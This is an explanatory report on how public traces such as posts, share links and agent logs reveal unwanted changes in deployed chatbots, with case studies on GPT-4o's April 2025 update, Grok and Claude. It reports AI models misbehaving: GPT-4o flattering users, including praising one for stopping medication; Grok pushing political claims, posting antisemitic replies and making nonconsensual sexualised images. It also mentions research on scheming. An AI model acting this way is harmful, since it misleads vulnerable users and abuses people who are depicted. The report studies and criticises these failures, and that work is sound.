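# Detecting behavioural regressions in deployed AI models from public interaction traces

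## What is a behavioural regression, and which public traces can show one?

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep changing after release. The companies that run them retrain them, rewrite the standing instructions sent with every message, add tools and replace the software that delivers the answers. Most of these changes are meant to improve the model, but some make it behave worse, and a few unintentionally alter what it praises, recommends or refuses.

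Users leave a large public record of what models say and do. It includes complaints on social media, screenshots, shared conversations, replies from chatbots that post under their own accounts, and code that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) contribute to public projects. Whether this record can reveal an unwanted change before the developer's own tests do depends on what counts as a change and when it counts as discovered.

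### Behaviour, values and capability

A behavioural regression is an unwanted change in how a deployed model behaves, compared with how it behaved before. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, put the comparison into a formula. Choose a behaviour, a metric B that puts a number on it, and a threshold ε. A behavioural shift has occurred between two successive versions if

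|B(new version) − B(old version)| > ε

Their invented example is a medical chatbot, and the metric is the share of emergency questions it answers by urging the user to call for help at once. The share is 85% in the original model, 90% after further training on medical facts, and 20% after a new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. With ε at 10 percentage points, only the fall to 20% counts.

The formula treats rises and falls alike, so someone must judge separately whether a change is unwanted, and people can disagree. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, because long pauses had made the screen appear frozen. Users complained that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic preferred the lower default for about a month, but later called the change the wrong tradeoff in *An update on recent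 Claude Code quality reports*. This was a behavioural regression without any loss of capability, since a user could restore the old setting with a command.

A value shift is a behavioural regression in what the model favours, endorses or refuses, rather than in what it can do. For example, a chatbot that used to set out both sides of a dispute over immigration might now argue for one of them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) devised a way to measure such shifts. They separate value-laden questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is. For each of 11 topics, they asked a model 50 value-laden questions and sampled five answers to each. An LLM judge (a language model that classifies or scores text) then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.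 The averages of these probabilities are the model's position on the topic, and the difference between two versions' positions is the size of the shift.

One small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, its probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These were laboratory models in training, not deployed services. They showed no degradation on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This finding matters most for detection because it shows that tests of ability can miss a large change in a model's positions.

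A model loses a capability when it can no longer do something it could do before. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) uses "regression" in this narrower sense. For example, a model might correctly judge whether a document answers a search query, while its successor misjudges the same document and query. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) describes updates that raise average accuracy but make some individual answers worse.

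Averages can hide a shift in values too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition drift" to mean a change in stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan trained two small open models on harmful medical advice. The change was mainly in particular tendencies, so a single overall score would have missed it.

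### The deployed service

The word "model" covers a good deal of machinery. A user's message goes to a deployed service, whose core is the weights, the numbers that training produces. Around the weights sit:

- the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions;
- routing, the rules that pick which of several models handles a message;
- memory, meaning notes carried over from the user's earlier conversations;
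- tools, such as web search;
- filters that block or replace text;
- the serving software that runs the weights on the company's machines.

An operator can change anything on this list without training new weights. If it does not tell users, the result is a silent change.

Claude Code's problems in the spring of 2026 came entirely from these parts outside the model. Anthropic traced them to the lower reasoning default, a caching bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of its messages. Customers who used the same models through the API, which lets other software call a model, were unaffected.

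Instructions of this kind change often. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents in a sealed environment, typed the same short sentence into each and intercepted the first request to the main model. In the latest release of every agent, the user's sentence made up less than 0.1% of what the model received. The instructions or tools changed in 29% of the 1,867 steps from one release to the next. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, cutting the request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. The next release restored them a day later. A user who noticed odd behaviour that day and checked again after the next release would have found the old tools back in place.

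Models with the same name can also behave differently depending on where they are accessed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the website and half through the API versions that OpenAI provides for testing the chat models. Another model played a user absorbed in conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. ChatGPT-4o showed harmful behaviours such as escalation and flattery at nearly twice the intensity through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction. The exact ratios deserve little weight because each condition had only fourteen conversations, but the main results held whichever grader the team used. When the team tested one API version again two months later, its behaviour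 had reversed.

A model's behaviour can change even under a fixed version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of one model's bias on yes-or-no moral questions halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers suspected the serving layer but could not identify the mechanism, and they found no notice from the provider. Public traces similarly record what the service did but seldom show which part of it changed.

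### The kinds of public trace

A public trace is a publicly accessible record of an interaction with a model or of an agent's actions. The main kinds differ in how much of the exchange they show and how easy they are to fake.

| Public trace | Whole exchange visible? | Could a user forge it? | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post without evidence | No | Yes, by mere assertion | Prompt, answer, model version |
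| Screenshot | Seldom | Yes, by editing the image | Earlier turns, settings |
| Share link | Yes | Hard | Memory and settings; on some platforms date and version |
| Public bot reply | Yes, as a thread | Hard while the post is online | System prompt, model version |
| Consented chat dataset | Yes | Hard | The company's own app around the model |
| Published coding-agent log | Yes, with tool use | Depends on who stores the file | Sometimes the model's name |
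| Agent's edit or pull request | No, only the result | Authorship labels can mislead | Prompt, reasoning, commands |

A complaint alone gives a researcher nothing to rerun, but it may describe a problem that nobody thought to test for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) make this case for individual reports in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Their leading example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. They also note that social media, as a reporting channel, favours failures that make an entertaining post, and that posts about a serious flaw affecting a small group may never spread.

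Screenshots can also provide some evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and share links that documented scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users did not intend. They value screenshots because these show agents working outside chat windows, often with a comment from the person who was there. They also list four ways a report can mislead: someone may have doctored the image, exaggerated what happened, mistaken an ordinary error for intent, or presented an experiment as everyday use. The last three can occur even when the transcript is genuine.

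A share link opens a conversation on the chatbot's own site. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that such pages cannot be doctored or faked. That is plausible for the text, but a user can still coax a model into a strange answer over many turns and then quote only the last one, or rely on saved settings that the page may not display. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 shared conversations from five platforms, each with its full sequence of turns. The gaps in its metadata are serious for anyone looking for a change, because a conversation without a date cannot be placed before or after that change. Only the ChatGPT and Grok pages gave a time for each turn, and the Claude and Perplexity pages gave neither times nor a model version.

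*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads from X in which people talked with Grok, xAI's chatbot, between March and October 2025. Each post has a timestamp, and threads often include several people. The public dataset contains post identifiers instead of text, so later readers have to fetch the posts from X and presumably lose any that have since disappeared. The conversations lean towards elections, wars and vaccines, which makes them useful for finding value shifts, but they provide little evidence of how Grok behaves in private.

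Consented chat datasets come from people who agreed to let researchers keep their conversations. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT models in exchange, and LMSYS-Chat-1M recorded a million conversations with 25 models through one website. Yan and colleagues object that a single neutral interface leaves out the product built around each model. A dataset collected this way can therefore miss a change that a company makes only in its own app. Researchers also can't simply pool the sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which draws on both ShareChat and WildChat, notes that any comparison between them also reflects differences in collection method, geography and model version.

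Coding agents leave the most detailed traces. A log may hold the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and every command with its result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 14,789 chat histories that developers had left in public code repositories as plain text files, which they could have edited. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool, and warn that these developers are early adopters. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, avoided both problems by taking 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, from the code-sharing site GitHub, which itself displays the logs of agents that run on its servers in public projects. Nearly all the sessions in *AgentLogs* come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and 25.3% do not record which model ran.

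Where no log exists, an agent's work may still be visible in edits or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five agents. These show what an agent produced, but not which files it read or whether it ran the tests. Identifying the author also takes some inference. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that AIDev relies on bot accounts, labels and data attached to each code change. Agents leave some of these clues only because their system prompts instruct them to. Paixão and colleagues found that in August 2025 OpenCode, another coding agent, dropped its instruction to sign code changes. Anyone counting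 its signatures could have mistaken that edit for a fall in activity.

### What the developer has instead

Developers use different evidence. Before a release, they run offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared prompts outside real use. In an A/B test, they give some users the new version and others the old, then compare the reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures. After release, developers also have production data, the private records of real conversations, which are far larger than most public collections. Richards and colleagues mention a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations with coding agents, from which its researchers published only aggregate figures.

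### A clock with seven points

Any claim that one party noticed a change before another needs a common timeline. Seven moments matter:

1. Start of the change: the altered service reaches its first users.
2. First public sign: somebody posts a trace of the new behaviour, whether or not anyone understands it.
3. Recognition by outsiders: people outside the company conclude that the service has changed.
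4. Recognition by the developer: the company's staff conclude that something is wrong.
5. Proof of cause: somebody shows which alteration produced the behaviour.
6. Disclosure: the developer tells the public what happened.
7. Repair: the unwanted behaviour stops.

Detection lag is the time from the start of a change until a given observer recognises it, so each observer has its own lag. The events are numbered for reference and can happen in a different order. For example, OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update before it had worked out the causes. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower reasoning default in an in-product message when it made the change, but acknowledged the harm only later.

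Whether users or Anthropic were faster to catch the caching bug in Claude Code depends on which events are timed. The bug went live on 26 March 2026. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the start, and disclosed the bug on 23 April, after 28 days. Users had been complaining since early March, before this bug existed, because the lower reasoning default was already in place. A complaint posted on 1 April could therefore have been about the default, the bug or neither. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

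Outsiders can detect a behavioural regression without being able to identify its cause. InfoQ (2026) reports that the developer Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her analysis did not establish which internal changes were responsible. To find those, the company behind Claude Code had to examine its own code and prompts.

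Outsiders usually learn when a change started only if the developer discloses it, and they learn when the developer recognised a fault only from the developer's later account. Kirgis and colleagues could establish that the model they tested had changed at some point in a two-month gap. OpenAI gave no start date, so their detection lag could have been anything from a day to two months.

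## Who noticed the change in GPT-4o in April 2025, and how soon?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the rollout was complete by Friday. By the following Tuesday, the company was withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The episode has become the usual example of the public catching a fault that a laboratory missed. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account of those days, so that reading can be checked against the dates.

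### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and gave users little notice. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving, changes to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

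Complaints reached OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on the day of the update. *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (The Star, 2025) reports that a user wrote on 25 April that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and that Altman agreed and promised a fix. An article dated 26 April, which appears below The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), quotes him as admitting that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for praising too heavily.

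Users posted dozens of examples over the weekend. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which the chatbot warmly encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (Live Science, 2025) includes a post of 27 April in which it reassured a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. The most worrying example came from a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication, which Gerken reported for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

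OpenAI staff spent two days watching early usage and what the company calls "internal signals, including user feedback". By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid destabilising the service. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to follow that day.

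This was a value shift because the model now endorsed plans and beliefs it should have questioned. It was also unwanted by OpenAI's own standard, since the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users.

OpenAI's detection lag was three days, counted from the 24 April rollout. But Altman's post on Sunday 27 April blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and the previous update had gone out on 27 March. At least one user complained before the April rollout. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an 18 April post in which Craig Weiss called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met".

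| Observer | Earliest dated sign | Days after the 27 March update | Days after the 24 April rollout began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Weiss, on X | 18 April | 22 | Six days before it |
| Sam Altman, on X | 25 April | 29 | 1 |
| OpenAI as a company | 27 April | 31 | 3 |

Weiss may have been reacting to the March version. He may instead have been in OpenAI's trial of versions of the April update, since the company has not said when that trial ran. In either case, the three-day figure makes OpenAI look better than it should, because it counts from the second of two updates that changed the model in the same direction.

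The rollback undid only that second step. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI went back to the March version, although it was also sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can miss this drift, because each step may look small.

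### How OpenAI trained the update

After a chat model's initial training, OpenAI refines it in two stages. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

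For the April update OpenAI added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. A simplified version with two signals shows how an addition like this can change a model's conduct:

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

Here P is the score from the primary reward signal, U is the score from user ratings, and w is the weight on the ratings. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on P and 0.9 on U. When w is zero, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.8 to 0.5. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, because its lead on U outweighs the candid answer's lead on P. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

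OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update combined the new signal with improvements to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It found that memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

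Other accounts differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside OpenAI, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, part of the problem was outside the model's weights. Neither of OpenAI's two public explanations reports an experiment that separates these causes, such as retraining the model without the ratings signal. The account of the cause is therefore an informed judgement by the people best placed to make one, and outsiders have had no way to test it.

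### The checks it passed

The update went through four kinds of review before release. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Such a test was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. These tests might not have caught this update, because a test of whether a model adopts the user's political opinions could easily miss lavish praise for a bad business plan.

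OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A user who says they have stopped taking their medication and wants to be congratulated has no malicious intent and may not be asking a question. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mainly to track overall progress.

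In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well. The test was a reliable measure of whether people liked the answers, but OpenAI could not use it to judge whether the answers were good.

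It also could not easily show how people would feel once the flattery was everywhere. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that flattering answers win when users compare two side by side but grate when every answer is flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, supports part of this guess by conceding that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

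That left the "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge how it comes across. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and opened a channel on the company's internal chat system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule a vague unease than a specific complaint about sycophancy.

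According to both accounts, staff gave a warning before launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. OpenAI has since said that this decision was wrong and that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". Experienced readers of the model's answers could sense a fault that nobody had yet built a measure for, which is an advantage of qualitative evidence. It is less clear how much weight such a hunch should carry. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If testers usually feel some unease, stopping for every hunch would block many good releases. A smaller step than stopping the release would have been to test the hunch by giving the old and new versions the same few hundred prompts and grading the answers for flattery.

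### Did the public beat the laboratory?

Dai and colleagues give the common interpretation, that users' feedback was essential and that OpenAI noticed because enough people tweeted about the same problem. There is good evidence that the posts reached the company. Altman first acknowledged the problem in a reply to one of them, and in its first explanation OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

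The company's automatic monitoring was also poorly suited to detecting the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigations team was then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Such monitoring did work later, when there was a countable signal. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. The release note does not mention complaints or any other reason for the withdrawal.

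None of this shows how much the posts contributed in April. "User feedback" could mean posts on X, ratings inside ChatGPT, messages to customer support or all of these, and OpenAI has never separated them. Nobody can say whether the company would have reached the same conclusion on Sunday, or a week later, without the posts on X and Reddit. The claim that the public noticed first is wrong for the April version, because OpenAI's own testers had doubts before the rollout began.

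The posts probably mattered most because they countered the A/B test results. A tester's remark about tone gives a manager little reason to reject a version that users prefer. A screenshot of the chatbot praising someone for stopping their medication is much harder to dismiss, and hundreds of similar complaints suggest that the problem is widespread.

However, the posts were poor measurements. Many of the prompts were jokes or deliberate provocations, which Dai and colleagues compare to informal red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Entrepreneur reproduces a complaint dated 27 April about GPT-4.1, a model that the update did not change. The reporter whose article appeared in The Star asked ChatGPT a question from one of the viral screenshots and got a noticeably milder answer, possibly because OpenAI had already changed the service.

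Sycophancy was also unusually easy for the public to notice. Dai and colleagues point out that it seemed to affect every kind of user and that anyone could produce a funny or alarming example in a minute. Slower changes, such as some users' growing emotional reliance on GPT-4o, drew far less attention.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour and personality problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. By the end of July, Georgetown Law noted, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

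OpenAI published figures on sycophancy in August, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company had begun to score answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resemble real use, and to use the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The A/B result is more informative because it measures flattery separately from whether users enjoyed it, which the April test did not do. The card does not give the initial rate of sycophantic answers, and its baseline is a later GPT-4o, so the figures cannot show how much the April version had regressed.

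OpenAI has since widened its testing. In October 2025 it published safety evaluations comparing the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, and reported on its work with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress. In 2026 it also estimated how often GPT-5.5 produced forbidden content on prompts representative of real traffic.

OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. Its release notes now cover some very small adjustments, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". That entry lists no known limitations, although one for a June 2025 voice update does. In an entry of 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally lowered GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting, which gives the model more time to reason before it answers, on 10 January. The company had restored the setting after 25 days,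 and none of the January notes mentions the reduction.

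## In which other cases did outsiders see a change before the developer explained it?

OpenAI's testers had misgivings about GPT-4o before the April update reached the public, which makes that case a weaker example of public detection. Six other episodes between May 2025 and April 2026 are stronger examples. Three involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which made unprompted political claims, posted antisemitic replies and edited photographs to undress the people in them. In two others, Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers for weeks. In the sixth, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins unusually often.

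### Grok's replies about South Africa and Hitler

Grok replies to people on X from its own account, so anyone can read its answers. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked it about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok answered the question and then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It kept returning to the subject for several hours.

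Readers could see that something was wrong without knowing how Grok had behaved the week before, because a lecture on South African farms is off topic in reply to a question about baseball. Dozens of readers could compare such replies within minutes. xAI later said the change began at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, so outsiders recognised it on the same day.

xAI said on Thursday 15 May that someone had altered the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident that February. Outsiders could see the replies but not the record of who had edited the prompt, so they had to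 rely on xAI's account of the cause.

Before xAI explained the change, a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic. Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", SpaceDaily reported. xAI later said that there was an instruction in the prompt, but denied having approved it. A chatbot's remarks about its own instructions can give investigators something to check, but cannot establish who wrote those instructions or why.

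xAI promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. It would also set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

Both remedies were soon tested. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to the published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Outsiders can rarely see a possible cause before its effect, but here anyone could have read the new line on GitHub before the offensive replies appeared.

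However, xAI eventually gave a different explanation. In the statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed code "upstream" of the bot. The update brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Musk had offered another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

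If xAI's account is right, the file on GitHub did not contain everything that Grok received. Someone who compared the published versions would have found a plausible cause but missed the change that xAI considered decisive. The two changes may also have acted together, and outsiders cannot separate their effects without rerunning the old service with each change removed in turn.

xAI acknowledged the problem while it was still fresh. On 8 July, Grok's account posted that the company was aware of the replies and was removing them. It thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it to identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That is fairly direct credit to the public, although a company that also owns the social network has a reason to compliment its users. The promised monitoring team had not prevented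 16 hours of such replies.

Both episodes were value shifts. Grok could still look up baseball statistics, but what it chose to assert had changed.

### What the counts of Grok's images measured

In the third Grok case, a behaviour that xAI appeared to have stopped came back. In May 2025, an investigative report showed that Grok obeyed requests such as "remove her clothes" and posted the resulting pictures publicly. According to Digital Camera World (2026), Grok began refusing such requests after the report came out. By the end of the year, it was complying again.

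The exact start of the surge in sexualized Grok images is uncertain. *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that a growing number of users were succeeding with requests for such images on 20–22 December. Musk announced a new image-editing feature on 24 December, but The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature's arrival to 29 December. If the Garbage Day analysis is right, the first public signs of the surge came before the feature usually blamed for it.

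Use of Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that it had made of him in a bikini. The bot had posted 311,762 images in the preceding nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that it posted more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January.

Because those images were public, outside groups could sample them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users. A Google model labelled each image for the apparent age and gender of anyone shown, and for "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

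Conger and her colleagues worked with 525,000 images. One AI model picked out those containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million and also used AI to help classify the sample.

Two smaller studies each covered a single day. According to TechSpot, the researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the bot's output for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images.

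| Who counted | Period covered | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted over nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total |
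| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January | 24 hours of output | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| CIR | 7 January | 1,625 abusive requests | 72% concerned images of women |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. The New York Times figure covers only women. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition covered swimwear as well as sexual positions. CIR selected only abusive requests, so its sample can be used to describe the victims but not to estimate how common the abuse was.

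The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images CCDH sampled, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to 4.6 million images gives CCDH's headline estimate of about 3 million. The sample is large enough that chance adds little error to this estimate, and the definition of "sexualised" affects it far more.

The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children and scaled them up to 23,338. The count could easily have been 20 higher or lower by chance, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In a sample of the same size from a slightly earlier period, Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. Later accounts omit this uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services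 Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which turns an estimate into a minimum and replaces CCDH's category with a narrower legal term.

Figures also changed as one outlet took them from another. Indicator gives Oh's 6,700 images as the total for a whole day, while TechSpot gives it as an hourly figure. TechSpot is almost certainly right, because the New York Times estimate works out at about 8,300 images an hour.

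These counts established the scale of the abuse, but they are weaker evidence that Grok had become more likely to comply with requests for sexualised images. The number of such images also depends on how many people ask for them. Musk's post led many people to try the feature, and none of the groups measured how often Grok refused or reported the proportion of sexualised images before the feature's announcement. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not separate edited pictures from newly invented ones or tell whether the people shown had consented. The contrast between Grok's refusals after May and its compliance in December is better evidence of a value shift.

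A repeated count gave more information about the repair. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the proportion of people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. According to DW, X announced on 14 January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. The fall was therefore visible at about the time of the announcement, and X may have begun to restrict the bot earlier. It had limited image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, but this would mainly have reduced the number of images and need not have changed their content.

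The public record also covered only part of the service. On Grok's own website and app, where the results were private, AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit pictures than on X.

It is hard to say when the company recognised the problem. On 31 December, Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two young girls that Grok had made three days earlier. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* explains in its text, but not in its headline, that a user had demanded a "sincere apology" from the chatbot. Because Grok generated the apology, it is not evidence of what xAI's staff knew. X's safety team gave the first official response on Saturday 3 January and blamed the users who had written the prompts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

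Those official statements covered users' conduct and new restrictions but did not explain why Grok had stopped refusing. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) came closer to an answer in June 2026, when it found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and had broken Canadian privacy law. Unlike researchers who sample public posts, regulators can demand internal records.

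### Claude's two periods of lower quality

Claude's users had a harder task, because every model gives some poor answers and a single one is weak evidence of a change. In August 2025, people began to report that Claude's responses were worse or inconsistent. At first the poor responses looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

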